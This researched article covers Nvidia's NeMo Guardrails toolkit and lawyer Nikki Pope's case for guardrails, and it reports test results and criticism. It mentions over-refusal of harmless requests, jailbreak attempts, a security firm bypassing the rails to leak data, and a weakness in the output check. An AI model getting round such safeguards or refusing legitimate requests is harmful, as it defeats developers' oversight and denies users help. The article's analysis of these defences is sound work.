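# Nikki Pope on guardrails for generative AI and Nvidia's NeMo Guardrails

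## Nikki Pope, Nvidia and the release of NeMo Guardrails in 2023

Nikki Pope is a lawyer who heads work on AI and legal ethics at Nvidia, the dominant maker of chips used to train and run AI models. NeMo Guardrails is a free, open-source toolkit for setting limits on chatbots, which Nvidia released on 25 April 2023. A guardrail, or rail, is a rule or check that operates while an AI application runs. It limits what goes into the underlying model, what comes out, or what the application may do. Pope has argued publicly for such rails as one safety measure among several, but it was Jonathan Cohen, then Nvidia's vice president of applied research, who presented the toolkit.

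### From sentencing algorithms to Nvidia

Pope came to AI through criminal justice. Around 2005 she joined the advisory board of the Northern California Innocence Project, which works to exonerate wrongly convicted people. In *AI Mythbusting*, a 2024 episode of the podcast Tech'ed Up, she recalled that this led her to look at how the justice system uses technology. She left her law firm to become managing director of the High Tech Law Institute at Santa Clara University's law school, where she studied predictive algorithms. Courts, prosecutors and police use these programs when deciding how to treat someone under arrest, for instance in setting bail or sentencing. Pope called the research "very eye-opening" about the problems with AI, particularly for women and minorities.

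According to NVIDIA's short biography *Nikki Pope*, Pope held management jobs in financial services, entertainment, consumer products and web services before law school, and later spent ten years as an attorney at the firm Cooley LLP. In 2015 she co-wrote *Pruno, Ramen, and a Side of Hope*, a book of stories about surviving wrongful conviction. She also co-founded the Pruno Fund, a nonprofit that helps exonerated people after their release from prison, according to the author's note to her *What Is Trustworthy AI?* Her later arguments about AI repeatedly return to harms that, like a wrongful conviction, happen to one identifiable person.

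Pope joined Nvidia in 2020, when a former partner at her old law firm called to offer her a newly created post, head of AI and legal ethics. She told Tech'ed Up that she "didn't know what that was", though she had been trying to get into Nvidia for years. She works there as in-house counsel, advises the teams that build AI systems, and leads Trustworthy AI, the company's initiative based on its principles of privacy, safety and security, transparency, and nondiscrimination. Guardrails are a small part of her job, which by her account ranges from the choice of vendors and training data to the uses of AI that Nvidia will and will not support.

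Pope's earliest Nvidia writing on AI safeguards was about documentation. Nvidia lists under her name a 2022 article, *Enhancing AI Transparency and Ethical Considerations with Model Card++*, which the company revised in October 2025. A model card is a document that records who built a model, what it is for, what data went into it, how it performs for different demographic groups and what its limits are. Margaret Mitchell, Timnit Gebru and other researchers proposed the format in 2019. Nvidia's version adds four parts, on bias, explainability, privacy, and safety and security. The article is written in the company's voice throughout ("we conducted market research"), so it is weak evidence of Pope's own views. In that research, 90% of the developers surveyed agreed that model cards were important. They most wanted information about performance and licensing, followed by ethical considerations.

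A model card helps people decide whether to use a model, but it has no effect on how a running application replies to customers.

### Why companies hesitated over chatbots

The chatbots that alarmed companies in early 2023 ran on large language models (LLMs), which are programs trained on large amounts of text. As Pope told Tech'ed Up, a person enters a prompt and the program predicts the next word of a response. Businesses wanted the technology for customer service because this method produces fluent prose on almost any subject. The same method can also produce sentences that sound likely but are false, discuss subjects the company wants to avoid, or repeat something vile from the training text. The industry calls a confident but untrue reply a "hallucination", but Pope rejects that word, and "false output" is plainer.

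Companies had already seen chatbots fail in public. In February 2023, Microsoft limited users of its Bing chatbot to five questions per session after the New York Times reported unsettling responses in long conversations, according to Cyprus Mail's *Nvidia releases software tools to help chatbots watch their language* (2023). Gizmodo's *Nvidia Open Sources Universal 'Guardrails' to Keep Those Dumb AIs in Line* reports that users had also got Bing to produce "Heil Hitler" and other racist statements. In the week before Nvidia's release, Snapchat opened its ChatGPT-based assistant, My AI, to all its users, and one of them manipulated it into producing a racial slur. Existing safeguards blocked other people who tried the same prompt, so they evidently worked for some users but not others.

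Karl Freund, an analyst at Cambrian AI, thought such episodes kept businesses away. He told TechTarget's *Nvidia NeMo Guardrails addresses trust concerns with AI bots* that many enterprises did not trust chatbots like ChatGPT and were therefore unwilling to deploy their own. A survey from the same week only partly supports him. Kahn (2023), in *Executives know the generative A.I. boom is a big deal*, reported a KPMG poll of 225 executives at US companies with annual revenues above $1 billion. Nine in ten had "moderate to highly significant" concerns about the risks of generative AI and doubts about how to reduce them, and only 6% thought their company had a mature programme for governing it. About 60% expected to wait roughly two more years before deploying a first system, and the main reasons they gave were cost and the lack of a clear business case. Better safeguards would address the concerns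 about risk but would not reduce costs, and might even raise them.

### Rails trained in and rails added around

The makers of LLMs already had a way to restrain them. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's replies, and further training adjusts the model towards the replies they prefer. *NeMo Guardrails* (Rebedea, Dinu et al., 2023), a paper that Nvidia researchers including Cohen published that October, calls limits trained into a model embedded rails. They stay with the model wherever it is used. But a company that builds an application on somebody else's model cannot easily change these rails, and every new limit needs a large set of human ratings.

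NeMo Guardrails sits between the user and the LLM without changing the model itself. It checks both inputs and outputs, and intervenes when one of the developer's rules applies. Rebedea and colleagues call these rules programmable rails. Developers can read the rules they have written and keep them when they switch models.

SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia open-sources software to add guardrails to AI chatbots* (2023) gives the example of a dentist's chatbot that will discuss the practice's services but not the receptionist's pay. No maker of a general-purpose model is going to train it to avoid that subject, but the dentist's software developer can add the restriction with a few lines of rules. Hardly any business, however, wants its chatbot to give instructions for building weapons, so it makes sense to train the model to refuse those requests for everyone.

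A rail added after training doesn't stop the model from generating an unwanted reply, so the check has to catch it. Such a check can guarantee little more than fewer failures. Nvidia offered the toolkit as a supplement to training, not a replacement, and called the approach "highly complementary" to reinforcement learning from human feedback in the technical post that accompanied the release. Kathleen Fisher, a director at the US defence research agency DARPA, had described the general idea at Nvidia's developer conference a month earlier. AIwire's *Nvidia's AI Safety Tool Protects Against Bot Hallucinations* quotes her on the "belts and suspenders" that developers could put on top of a model to catch problems and "drive the occurrence rate down".

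### The announcement

In *Right on Track*, the launch post on Nvidia's blog, Cohen promised software to help keep LLM applications "accurate, appropriate, on topic and secure". It would work with any LLM, including OpenAI's ChatGPT, and developers would need no machine learning training to use it. Developers write the rules in Colang, a modelling language that Nvidia made for the purpose. Cohen told TechCrunch that Nvidia had worked on the underlying system for "many years" and had realised only about a year before the release that it suited models like those behind ChatGPT. Slashdot's *Nvidia Releases a Toolkit To Make Text-Generating AI 'Safer'* reproduced the TechCrunch report.

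Cohen gave two reasons for releasing the toolkit for free. At a press briefing covered by AIwire, he said that AI safety was a problem for the whole community to work on together. He also told reporters, according to Cyprus Mail, that standards are hard to discuss when nobody has a means of implementing them. Few legal rules or industry standards for safe AI existed at the time. If regulators or the industry agreed on some, developers could write them into the toolkit as code.

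Nvidia also had money at stake. Cohen said at the media briefing that the company believed every enterprise in every industry would be able to use generative AI, Fierce Electronics reported. Those enterprises would need chips, and Kahn pointed out that their fears might slow Nvidia's sales. TechCrunch noted that the toolkit was also part of Nvidia's paid software and cloud services, and that the company would surely prefer customers to pay for the hosted version. However, the free version does not tie users to Nvidia hardware, since its Colang engine runs on ordinary processors, according to AIwire. Nvidia's commercial interest is a reason to read its launch claims with caution, but it does not count against the software itself.

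These are also Cohen's claims, not Pope's, and neither Cohen's post nor the technical post mentions her. Her known public remarks on generative AI begin in 2024, after the New York Times sued OpenAI for copyright infringement. That lawsuit prompted Techopedia's *The Big Interview With Nikki Pope*. It is unclear whether she had any part in designing the toolkit.

### Topical, safety and security rails

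Nvidia divided the toolkit's rails into three categories. A topical rail keeps a chatbot to the subjects its developer has chosen. Cohen's example in the launch post was a customer service assistant that declines to answer questions about the weather. The rail applies to both sides of the conversation, since either the customer or the chatbot may wander off the subject, and it can refuse or steer the conversation back.

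Other examples from the launch were more commercial. At the briefing, Cohen described a customer service chatbot that answers questions about a company's own products but declines to discuss a competitor's. In another example, a health care chatbot could tell a user that a question was not about health care and ask for a different one. Kahn reported an example from Nvidia in which a company's human resources chatbot answers employees' questions but is barred from discussing confidential matters, such as how many people across the firm have taken parental leave. Here the topical rail protects information only by refusing the question, so a careful company would presumably also keep the figures out of any files the chatbot can search.

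A safety rail is meant to stop false, toxic or otherwise inappropriate replies. Cohen wrote in the post that it can filter out unwanted language and ensure that an application refers only to credible sources. TechCrunch gave the example of a developer preventing a search chatbot from linking to disreputable academic journals. Kahn explained that the rail guards against false output by fact-checking the LLM's response, and that the toolkit uses other language models to check the main one for some rails. If the fact check finds no support for an answer, the chatbot can reply that it does not know, according to SiliconANGLE.

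Safety rails are by far the most ambitious category. It is fairly easy to decide whether a question concerns the weather, but deciding whether a statement is true may require knowledge that neither the model nor the company's documents contain, and people disagree about what is inappropriate. Nvidia's technical post nevertheless stated that safety rails "ensure" that interactions do not result in misinformation, then two sentences later said only that they "can help".

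A security rail limits the outside programs and services that an LLM can connect to or trigger. Developers needed such limits because they were starting to connect chatbots to other software through APIs, the interfaces one program uses to call another, so that the chatbots could act as well as write. An LLM with such connections could run malicious code, or a user with bad intentions could prompt it to make a harmful call. Nvidia's example was an allow list, in which the developer names the APIs that meet the company's security requirements and the LLM can interact only with those. Because this check compares a requested connection with a list and doesn't have to interpret language or judge truth, it should be far more predictable than a safety rail, provided the developer has drawn up the list with care.

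The boundaries between the categories were unclear from the start. "Jailbreaks" are attempts by users to talk a model out of its restrictions. SiliconANGLE put protection against them under security, while Nvidia's technical post put preventing such manipulation under safety. By October, Rebedea and colleagues were dividing rails into topical rails and "execution" rails, which included the safety checks.

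### What Nvidia conceded at the launch

In his boldest statement, Cohen told SiliconANGLE that LLMs are difficult to use if you are afraid of what they might say, and that "the guardrails system solves that problem." He was more careful in his own launch post, where he called making good rails "a hard problem" and expected it to need much further research as AI develops. The post fits better with everything else Nvidia admitted that week.

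Nvidia acknowledged to TechCrunch that the toolkit would not catch everything. Cohen added that developers control what is out of bounds and may draw their rails too broadly or too narrowly. The first mistake turns away customers with legitimate questions, and the second lets through replies the rails were supposed to stop. Cohen presented this control as a strength, telling AIwire that Nvidia had made the system programmable "precisely so that you have total control" over its logic. That control also leaves developers responsible for setting up Nvidia's toolkit well.

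Cohen also qualified the promise that the toolkit would work with any LLM. He told TechCrunch that it worked best with models that are "sufficiently good at instruction-following", which ruled out some of the open-source models of the time. This ability matters because the toolkit relies on language models to interpret messages and carry out some of the checks. Cohen also conceded to Kahn that some kinds of rail could raise the cost of running an application, which was awkward because many of KPMG's executives were already holding back over cost.

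Six months later, Rebedea and colleagues described the toolkit's limits more bluntly than anyone had at the launch. They wrote that programmable rails are "not a perfect solution" and that developers should, whenever possible, avoid relying on the toolkit alone, especially for safety. They recommended combining it with embedded rails and testing an application thoroughly before releasing it. They also cautioned against treating the sample rails that came with the software as sufficient, because the samples show how to build a rail and are not "out-of-the-box safety features".

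## How NeMo Guardrails works and how outsiders judged it

NeMo Guardrails reduces each message to a canonical form, a short standard label such as "ask about politics". Developers write rules for these labels instead of for specific phrases, because customers can raise an unwanted subject in too many ways to list.

### One message, step by step

Colang, the language for these rules, mixes plain English with the layout of the programming language Python. If a bank wants its chatbot to stay out of politics, its developer could begin with the lines below, which are modeled on an example from Nvidia's code on the documentation site Mintlify.

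```
define user ask about politics
  "Who deserves to win the election?"
  "Is the prime minister any good?"

define bot refuse politics
  "Sorry, I can only help with your banking."
```

The first block creates the label "ask about politics" and gives two examples of what a customer might type. The second gives the chatbot a labeled refusal. The developer then connects the two with a flow, which sets out how part of a conversation should go. This flow starts with `define flow politics`, followed by `user ask about politics` and `bot refuse politics`, which means the chatbot should give the refusal whenever a customer asks about politics.

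Now a customer types "Which party would be better for my mortgage?", which shares hardly a word with either example. The toolkit first converts the message into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and searches for the developer's examples with the most similar vectors. According to NVIDIA's *Colang Architecture Guide*, it puts the five closest into a prompt for the LLM, along with a description of the chatbot, a sample conversation and the current conversation. The LLM then generates a canonical form for the new message. The five examples might well include some about mortgages, so the LLM has to identify the question as one about politics.

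If the LLM labels the message "ask about politics", the second step falls to an ordinary program, the dialogue manager, which finds the flow for that label and reads off the next line. But unlike older chatbot systems, which sort messages into a fixed list, the LLM can make up a label. It might generate "ask about elections", for which the bank has no flow. In that case the LLM also proposes the next step, by analogy with similar flows. Rebedea and colleagues give the example of a travel chatbot with a flow for booking bus tickets, which the LLM should be able to adapt for a customer who wants a flight. The bank's chatbot may likewise refuse to discuss elections, but no written rule requires it to.

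The third step produces the reply. Because the developer has written a refusal, the toolkit uses it, or picks one at random if there are several, as NVIDIA's *Core Colang Concepts* explains. The LLM therefore does not write an answer about the parties. If the developer has supplied no wording, the LLM generates a reply to fit the chosen step, and the toolkit can add relevant passages from the company's documents to the prompt.

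A flow is therefore predictable once the message has the right label, and most of the uncertainty is in the labelling. Rebedea and colleagues tested the labelling on a set of small talk and a set of banking questions. The banking test had 231 messages covering 77 purposes. OpenAI's text-davinci-003 produced exactly the right label for 77% of the messages when it could use all the available examples. That fell to 65% with three examples per label and 50% with one, and the researchers recommended at least three. Another OpenAI model, gpt-3.5-turbo, scored only 38%, largely because it worded its labels in so many ways. Its score rose to 73% when the toolkit also accepted labels that were close in meaning.

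These scores probably understate how well the bank's politics rail would work. Telling apart 77 kinds of banking question is harder than telling banking from politics, and text-davinci-003 scored 89% on the broader categories of the small talk set. Even so, a developer who wrote only one example per subject would have had a poor rail.

### Asking an LLM to judge the text

Safety rails need another method, because no set of examples could cover every false or harmful sentence a model might generate. The 2023 toolkit sends the text to an LLM with a yes-or-no question.

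Two such checks handle moderation. The input check tests whether the customer's message would make a language model break moderation policies. The output check tests whether the chatbot's reply is legal, ethical and harmless. If either check fails, the chatbot gives a standard notice instead of its reply. The output prompt that Rebedea and colleagues printed includes the reply but not the customer's question, so a bare "yes, that would work" could presumably pass whatever the customer had asked.

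The fact-checking rail needs a source text, such as the bank's list of interest rates. Its prompt instructs the LLM to judge whether a passage from that text supports the reply, using the passage as its only evidence. On Slashdot, one reader asked how Nvidia could keep a program that doesn't know what words mean from saying incorrect things. The rail does this only in a narrow sense, because it compares the reply with the source text and will approve an out-of-date rate if the bank's list is out of date.

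For questions with no source text, Nvidia supplied a "hallucination rail", which has the LLM answer the same question several times and checks whether the answers agree. It usually asks for two extra answers, according to *Safeguarding Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of guardrail software. The idea is that invented details tend to change between attempts. A popular misconception that the model learned in training probably won't change, so the rail would likely miss it.

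### Nvidia's tests on 2023 models

Rebedea and colleagues tested moderation with 200 requests from two collections published by the AI company Anthropic. Half were genuine requests for help, and the rest were harmful prompts that people had rated as the most successful at drawing inappropriate replies from a model. In the results below, a request counts as blocked if the model refused it or a rail stopped it.

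| Model and rails | Harmful requests blocked | Harmless requests blocked |
|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-003, no moderation rails | 24% | 0% |
| text-davinci-003, input rail only | 87% | 3% |
| text-davinci-003, both rails | 97% | 5% |
| gpt-3.5-turbo, no moderation rails | 93% | 0% |
| gpt-3.5-turbo, both rails | close to 99% | 2% |

The rails made a large difference to text-davinci-003, whose training had given it only weak safeguards. The model could apparently recognise many harmful requests when asked about them directly, even though it would otherwise have answered them. Training had already taught gpt-3.5-turbo to refuse most harmful requests. Adding the rails blocked about six more of every hundred harmful requests, along with two of every hundred harmless ones. Whether that is a good trade depends on the business. A bank with thousands of ordinary customers for every malicious one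 would refuse far more legitimate questions than harmful ones.

The test was also small and fairly easy to pass. Each group contained only about a hundred requests, so one or two could noticeably shift the percentages for gpt-3.5-turbo. The harmful prompts came from research published in 2022, before the toolkit existed, so nobody had designed them to get past its rails.

Fact-checking did less well. The researchers took questions, passages and correct answers from MS MARCO, a public dataset, and had text-davinci-003 rewrite some of the answers so that they looked similar but the passage no longer supported them. Both OpenAI models judged about 80% of the answers correctly. Half the answers were supported, so guessing would have scored 50%. Gpt-3.5-turbo was better at spotting unsupported answers, while text-davinci-003 was better at approving supported ones. A company could reasonably use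 such a check to reduce errors, but one wrong verdict in five is too many for it to promise customers accurate answers.

A test of the hallucination rail used 20 questions with false premises, such as when the undersea city in the Gulf of Mexico was established. Without the rail, text-davinci-003 never identified a question as unanswerable; the rail caught 70% of these cases. With gpt-3.5-turbo, the rail raised the share of questions handled properly from 65% to 95%, though an appendix to the same paper gives the improvement as 25%, a difference of one question.

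The best moderation score came from the model that already had strong embedded rails, which fits the researchers' advice to use the toolkit alongside such rails. The toolkit performed very differently depending on the model and the number of examples, and a developer could easily choose a different model or number of examples from Nvidia's. This helps explain why the researchers wanted developers to test their own rails thoroughly before release, and the toolkit included evaluation tools for doing so.

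### Cost and delay

Each of these steps can require a call to an LLM, which costs the toolkit's user money and adds to the wait. Rebedea and colleagues estimated that labelling, choosing a next step and writing a reply together cost about three times as much as a single ordinary reply and took about three times as long. These calls must run in sequence because each depends on the result of the one before. Moderating both the input and the output adds two more calls, and the hallucination rail generates extra answers and makes another call to compare them.

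An outside test found a much longer delay. In *Constrained-Action AI Remediation for SIEM/XDR via a NeMo-Guardrails Proxy*, Koutidis, Kekatos and colleagues (2026) put the toolkit's largely default rails around a model that reads computer security logs. The share of 200 hostile inputs caught rose from 25% to 94.5%, with one false alarm among 1,000 ordinary log entries. But the median delay rose from 0.31 seconds to 14.14 seconds, because an input that passed the checks needed three calls in sequence.

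That comparison exaggerates how much rails generally slow a model. The researchers ran everything on one Apple computer, and the model without rails was quick partly because it usually just answered "no". Still, they concluded that the rails were too slow to control responses to attacks as they happened. Fourteen seconds would also be too long for a customer waiting for an account balance.

### Reactions in 2023

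The analysts TechTarget interviewed at the launch welcomed the toolkit. Karl Freund, who had blamed distrust for businesses' reluctance to use chatbots, expected it to "lower the anxiety level" and give companies confidence that they could control GPT-4. He also defended using one LLM to check another, arguing that conventional programming in a language such as C would never solve the problem. Dan Miller of Opus Research conceded that the arrangement might seem strange but thought it inevitable.

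Freund was right that conventional code would struggle with the bank customer's question about parties and mortgages. An LLM is a sensible choice of checker because it can handle the variety of human language, which a list of banned words can't. But it isn't necessarily reliable, as the 80% score for fact-checking that autumn showed.

Dan Newman of Futurum Research considered the toolkit an imperfect response to the ethical problems of LLMs. He valued it as an example of the industry regulating itself while governments had done little, and he expected companies such as Nvidia, Microsoft and Google to lead such efforts. But it is a rather weak example of self-regulation, because Nvidia gave developers a way to enforce limits without committing them or itself to any particular limit. For example, a company could install the software and write only one rule, against mentioning competitors.

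Zapier, which makes tools for connecting applications, also praised Nvidia. The Decoder's *Guardrails for ChatGPT* quotes its product lead for AI, Reid Robinson, welcoming the company's "proactive approach". Zapier was hardly neutral, since it was an early partner and one of the first users.

TechRadar's *We could say goodbye to ChatGPT weirdness thanks to Nvidia* praised the software but raised concerns about who would set the rules. Its reporter, Muskaan Saxena, wrote that without firm guidelines from elsewhere, users are "beholden to the morality and priorities of developers". Rebedea and colleagues at Nvidia largely agreed. They noted that people and organisations differ on which replies are acceptable, and suggested that each company reword the moderation prompts to reflect its own beliefs. This is harmless for a bank whose chatbot avoids politics, but it matters more when a chatbot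 gives health advice or is somebody's main source of news, because users generally can't see which subjects the developer has ruled out.

Gizmodo was more hostile, describing the toolkit as a "one-size-fits-all censorship bot". It attributed the phrase to Nvidia, but the wording was Gizmodo's own, and "one-size-fits-all" is wrong because every developer writes different rules. The complaint about censorship is easier to understand. One Slashdot commenter said it was absurd for an AI to refuse to engage when helping with a screenplay or a book by Foucault, and asked for settings that could vary with the situation. NeMo Guardrails provides such settings to the developer, but not to the person chatting.

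Gizmodo also doubted that the rails would catch everything. Soon afterwards, the Financial Times' *Nvidia’s AI software tricked into leaking data* (2023) reported that analysts at the security company Robust Intelligence had got past them within hours. Nvidia then fixed one of the causes, and Cohen called the software a "starting point".

### Researchers' criticisms and later versions

In an academic review, *Building Guardrails for Large Language Models*, Dong, Mu and colleagues (2024) argued that the toolkit's effectiveness depends closely on the search for similar examples. If the search returns poor matches, the LLM has little to guide it. *Safeguarding Large Language Models* repeats the point in almost the same words, so the two papers amount to one criticism. The criticism is fair, because accuracy fell sharply in Nvidia's own test when there were fewer examples. Nvidia also warns in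 its documentation, *Topical Rails*, that performance depends strongly on the number and quality of the examples.

Version 0.6.0 introduced an "embeddings only" mode, which Nvidia's *Guardrails Process* explains uses the closest match directly, without asking the LLM for a label. This saves time but makes the chatbot depend even more on the similarity search. Nvidia later added a method that needs no examples. As Nvidia's *Topic Control* describes, the developer writes a policy in ordinary English, for instance that the chatbot should not discuss politics or religion, and a model decides whether each message is on topic. This method avoids the problem of poor matches but still relies on a model's judgement.

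*OneShield* (2025), a paper presenting a rival system, argues that predefined rules make NeMo Guardrails inflexible and in need of constant updating. This is only partly true, since even in the 2023 version the LLM could propose a next step when no flow applied. A company that changes what its chatbot should discuss will have to change its rules, but it would have to make a similar change in any system that follows company policy.

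Ayyamperumal and Ge (2024), in *Current state of LLM Risks and AI Guardrails*, raised a problem with Freund's idea of using one LLM to check another. Models tend to favour their own outputs, so a model that both writes and checks a reply may be too lenient. They did not measure whether this happened in NeMo Guardrails, and such leniency would affect checks on replies much more than checks on customers' messages. NVIDIA's *Release Notes* say version 0.24.0 lets developers set up several checks, each with its own prompt and model. A bank can therefore use one company's model to write replies and another's to check them. That should reduce any favouritism, but two models trained on similar text may still share misconceptions.

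Ayyamperumal and Ge also complained that the toolkit had no control over the cost of a request, so a simple question could turn out to be unexpectedly expensive. Here Nvidia did a good deal:

- *NVIDIA/NeMo-Guardrails v0.6.0* lists a "single call" mode and a faster method of fact-checking. In this mode one LLM call covers both the rails' dialogue steps and the reply, as a changelog reproduced by Safety CLI explains.
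- Version 0.15.0 allowed input and output rails to run in parallel, according to the *Release Notes* for that version.
- Version 0.18.0 could store the results of earlier checks and reuse them, which the *Release Notes* present as a way to cut both delay and cost.
- Version 0.24.0 can log each model call, with the time it took and the amount of text it processed.

Nvidia now advertises a delay of about half a second for five rails running in parallel. These changes make rails cheaper and let developers see where the money goes, but none of them limits the cost of a single request. They also don't help developers who keep the slower arrangement, as the 14-second delay in 2026 showed.

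The broadest criticism, and the hardest for a new version to address, came from Dong and colleagues, who wrote that NeMo Guardrails and two similar tools provide only basic infrastructure, without thorough study of how to build a satisfactory guardrail from it. They wanted developers to follow the kind of process engineers use for safety-critical software, from precise specification to verification. They also wanted mathematical guarantees of how well a guardrail would withstand attack, because defences that work against known attacks often fail against stronger ones. *Safeguarding Large Language Models* credits the toolkit with features against false output, toxicity and privacy breaches but none for robustness, and it found none in the five other tools it compared.

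Nvidia took a small step towards such evidence with version 0.6.0, the first to include results from a vulnerability scan, which covered one of the sample chatbots. A bank that wrote its own flows, chose its own model and connected its own documents would have to run the tests again.

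## Pope's case for guardrails in 2024

Pope argued for guardrails in an interview, a company article and a podcast in 2024. Each time, she devoted only a few sentences to guardrails, within a longer argument about how AI already harms people and what companies should do about it.

### AI as a product under existing law

"At its core, AI is a product," Pope told Techopedia, and it should meet the safety requirements for other products of its kind. A self-driving car has to meet the requirements for cars, and it may need extra ones for detecting cyclists and pedestrians. In her view, existing rules on intellectual property, product liability and data privacy also apply to AI, and she quoted a warning from the US Federal Trade Commission that "there is no AI exemption from the laws on the books."

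Two of her examples involved chatbots. In April 2023, a chatbot wrongly accused a law professor of sexual assault on a trip the professor never took, and cited a Washington Post article that doesn't exist. If the professor sued for defamation, Pope said, a key question would be whether the company that deployed the chatbot or the person who entered the prompt was liable. She did not answer it. The other was a study in which chatbots writing recommendation letters called men "listeners" and "thinkers" but described women in terms of "beauty" and "grace". Pope warned that companies using LLMs to draft such letters might break US rules against employment discrimination.

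Pope told Techopedia that she would like to see several safety practices. Red-teaming, in which people attack a system to find its faults, can reveal problems before release. Benchmarks would give companies something to measure an AI's performance against, and a certification scheme could show customers that an AI had met minimum standards. Guardrails on "prompts, output, and topics" can help an AI avoid off-limits subjects. Her claim for guardrails is much more modest than Cohen's claim at the launch that the guardrails system "solves that problem".

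Pope also wanted the type of test to depend on the level of risk. A program that recommends films for a streaming service can do little damage, while one that recommends medical procedures needs more robust safety measures.

This is sensible, but it is harder to apply to a general-purpose chatbot than to a car, because the same chatbot can suggest both a film and a dose of medicine. Topical rails could help, although Pope did not make this point. A streaming service that confines its chatbot to films can reasonably treat it as low-risk, as long as customers can't easily get medical advice from it.

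### A repair for gaps in the data

On the Tech'ed Up podcast, Pope described guardrails as a way to fix a model after training. In the early days of image generators, she typed "American company CEO" into one and got four middle-aged white men. She added "diverse" and got some men with blond hair and some with dark hair. Her best result after more attempts was three white men and one Asian man, and she never got a woman or a Black person. She said the results had since become much better and the original prompt would produce one woman, which she linked to women being 25% of US chief executives.

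Pope said companies have to make sure the training data represent the people who will use a model, or "go back and after the fact, put in some sort of guardrails." She did not mention NeMo Guardrails, whose original rails dealt with text.

Her test suggests that such a repair has limits. A simple guardrail for an image generator would add a word such as "diverse" to every request for pictures of chief executives. Pope added the word by hand, and the generator still drew only men. A check on the finished pictures could have rejected them, but it could not have produced a picture of a woman if the model never drew one. Rules added after training work better when the model can already give an acceptable answer and only has to be steered towards it. Somebody also has to decide what counts as a fair set of pictures. One woman in four matches Pope's figure for the present, but a company making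 posters for a careers fair might want two.

Pope was more enthusiastic about better data than about guardrails. She praised Te Hiku Media, a radio station in New Zealand that built a speech recognition system for a dialect of the Māori language. Local people told stories and read articles aloud to create the data, and income from licensing the system goes back to the community. She contrasted this with medical AI that might not understand a Swahili-speaking woman with a problem in her pregnancy. The most a guardrail could do is detect the language and pass the patient to somebody who speaks it. That would not improve the model's Swahili, but it would be a lot safer than relying on the model's guess.

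Nvidia's article *What Is Trustworthy AI?*, published under Pope's name shortly before the company's March 2024 developer conference, treats guardrails and bias separately. It is a company text that never uses "I" and mentions many Nvidia products, so it is better evidence of Nvidia's position than of hers. According to the article, developers of trustworthy AI "understand that no model is perfect" and explain a model's limitations to customers and the public. The article discusses NeMo Guardrails and its topical, safety and security rails under the principle of safety and security.

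The article discusses bias under nondiscrimination. It recommends looking for patterns that suggest an algorithm is discriminatory, changing the variables a model uses, and filling gaps in the data with synthetic examples. The section never mentions guardrails, and its main example has little to do with discrimination. It describes synthetic images of extreme weather and traffic accidents for training self-driving cars.

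### Harms outside the chatbot

The harms Pope stresses most occur in policing, lending and health care and have little to do with chatbots. She told Tech'ed Up about a man in Detroit whom police wrongly arrested in front of his wife and children after using facial recognition. He went to jail, had a heart attack and lost his job. She also imagined a single mother applying for a mortgage and being treated unfairly by an AI whose training data are biased against single mothers. In the Techopedia interview she gave the example, without naming a particular system, of an AI that treats Black kidney patients worse than white ones, which could threaten the Black patients' lives.

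NeMo Guardrails could not have prevented the arrest in Detroit, because facial recognition compares photographs and involves no conversation for a rail to check. A more accurate system might have helped, as might a police rule against arresting someone on a match alone. People might call that rule a guardrail in the everyday sense, but developers could not write it in Colang.

Even if the bank in Pope's mortgage example used a chatbot to tell applicants its decisions, the rails would probably miss the discrimination. They generally check one conversation at a time, and a message rejecting the single mother could be polite, on topic and accurate about the bank's decision. To find the bias, the bank would have to compare its rejection rate for single mothers with the rate for similar applicants. The same problem applies to the recommendation letters, which chatbots did write, because a single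 letter praising a woman's grace would pass most output checks.

The toolkit is much better suited to the law professor's case. A company could bar its chatbot from discussing crimes by named people, and a fact-checking rail could block an accusation that the company's documents do not support. But a general-purpose chatbot takes questions about anybody and has no such documents to check against. Even with such documents, the fact-checking rail made frequent mistakes in Nvidia's own test.

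Pope could fairly reply that she proposed guardrails as one measure among several, not as a cure for wrongful arrests, and that her other measures do address some of these harms. A good benchmark could expose the biased mortgage model, and existing law could give the applicant a claim against the bank. The poor fit between rails and bias therefore does not refute her case, but it is a problem for anyone who sees NeMo Guardrails as Nvidia's answer to the harms she describes.

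A weakness of her list, however, is that the measures that best fit those harms were the least developed. In the interview, she said that tools for assessing bias "are being developed", that benchmarks "would be helpful" and that certification "could help". NeMo Guardrails was already free to download, which made it the easiest measure to start with. It would have kept a bank's chatbot on topic but would not have made the bank's mortgage model any fairer.

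Certification would also help buyers more than the people Pope worries about. She said it could help "customers and users", but the man in Detroit was neither. The police chose the technology, so he had no chance to check whether it was certified. He would need laws that bind the police, or a right to compensation afterwards.

### Toasters and "hallucinations"

Pope wants people to stop describing AI in human terms. When someone says they talked with ChatGPT, she objects that the program was only predicting words. She told Tech'ed Up that people should "think of it like it's a toaster" and, if the toast burns, turn the dial down and tinker until they get the toast they want. She rejects the word "hallucination" for the same reason: "People, humans, hallucinate. LLMs create incorrect information."

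Pope's preferred wording, that a product gives out false information, is useful because it naturally leads people to ask who built the product, who tested it and who put it in front of customers. Saying that a chatbot "hallucinates" makes the fault seem to lie in some strange mental life of its own. Her wording fits her view that AI is a product under existing law.

The toaster comparison is less helpful for finding and fixing errors. Burnt toast is easy to see, but a false accusation with a newspaper citation looks just like a true one. An LLM also has no single dial for accuracy, and adding rails can block harmless requests, as happened in Nvidia's tests.

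### Conference panels

Pope also spoke at conferences in 2024, but written accounts of these events contain little about her views. On 18 March she joined a panel at Nvidia's developer conference with an Nvidia lawyer and speakers from Santa Clara University and the Mozilla Foundation. Nvidia's *Beyond the Output*, the official description, lists human involvement and reducing toxic content among the panel's subjects. Futurum Group's *AI in Context* (2024), by an analyst who watched the panel online, attributes no statement to Pope.

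In August, Pope was on an AI safety panel at Black Hat, a security conference in Las Vegas. According to *Black Hat 2024* (2024), an attendee's report on the blog of the software security company Mend.io, the panellists agreed that people will get around whatever guardrails developers put up. They wanted models to learn right from wrong instead, as a toddler learns not to touch a hot stove after touching it once. The report is too loose to count as evidence of what Pope thinks, because it attributes this view to all four panellists and quotes none of them. It also describes them all as red-teamers, though Pope is a lawyer, and comparing a model to a toddler is the sort of language she dislikes. If Pope did agree with the other panellists, she had become considerably more doubtful about guardrails since the Techopedia interview.

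NVIDIA (2024) also reported that Pope gave a keynote that month at DEF CON, a hacker conference, on the importance of fairness and safety in algorithms. The topic matches her other remarks, but the company published none of what she said in the keynote.

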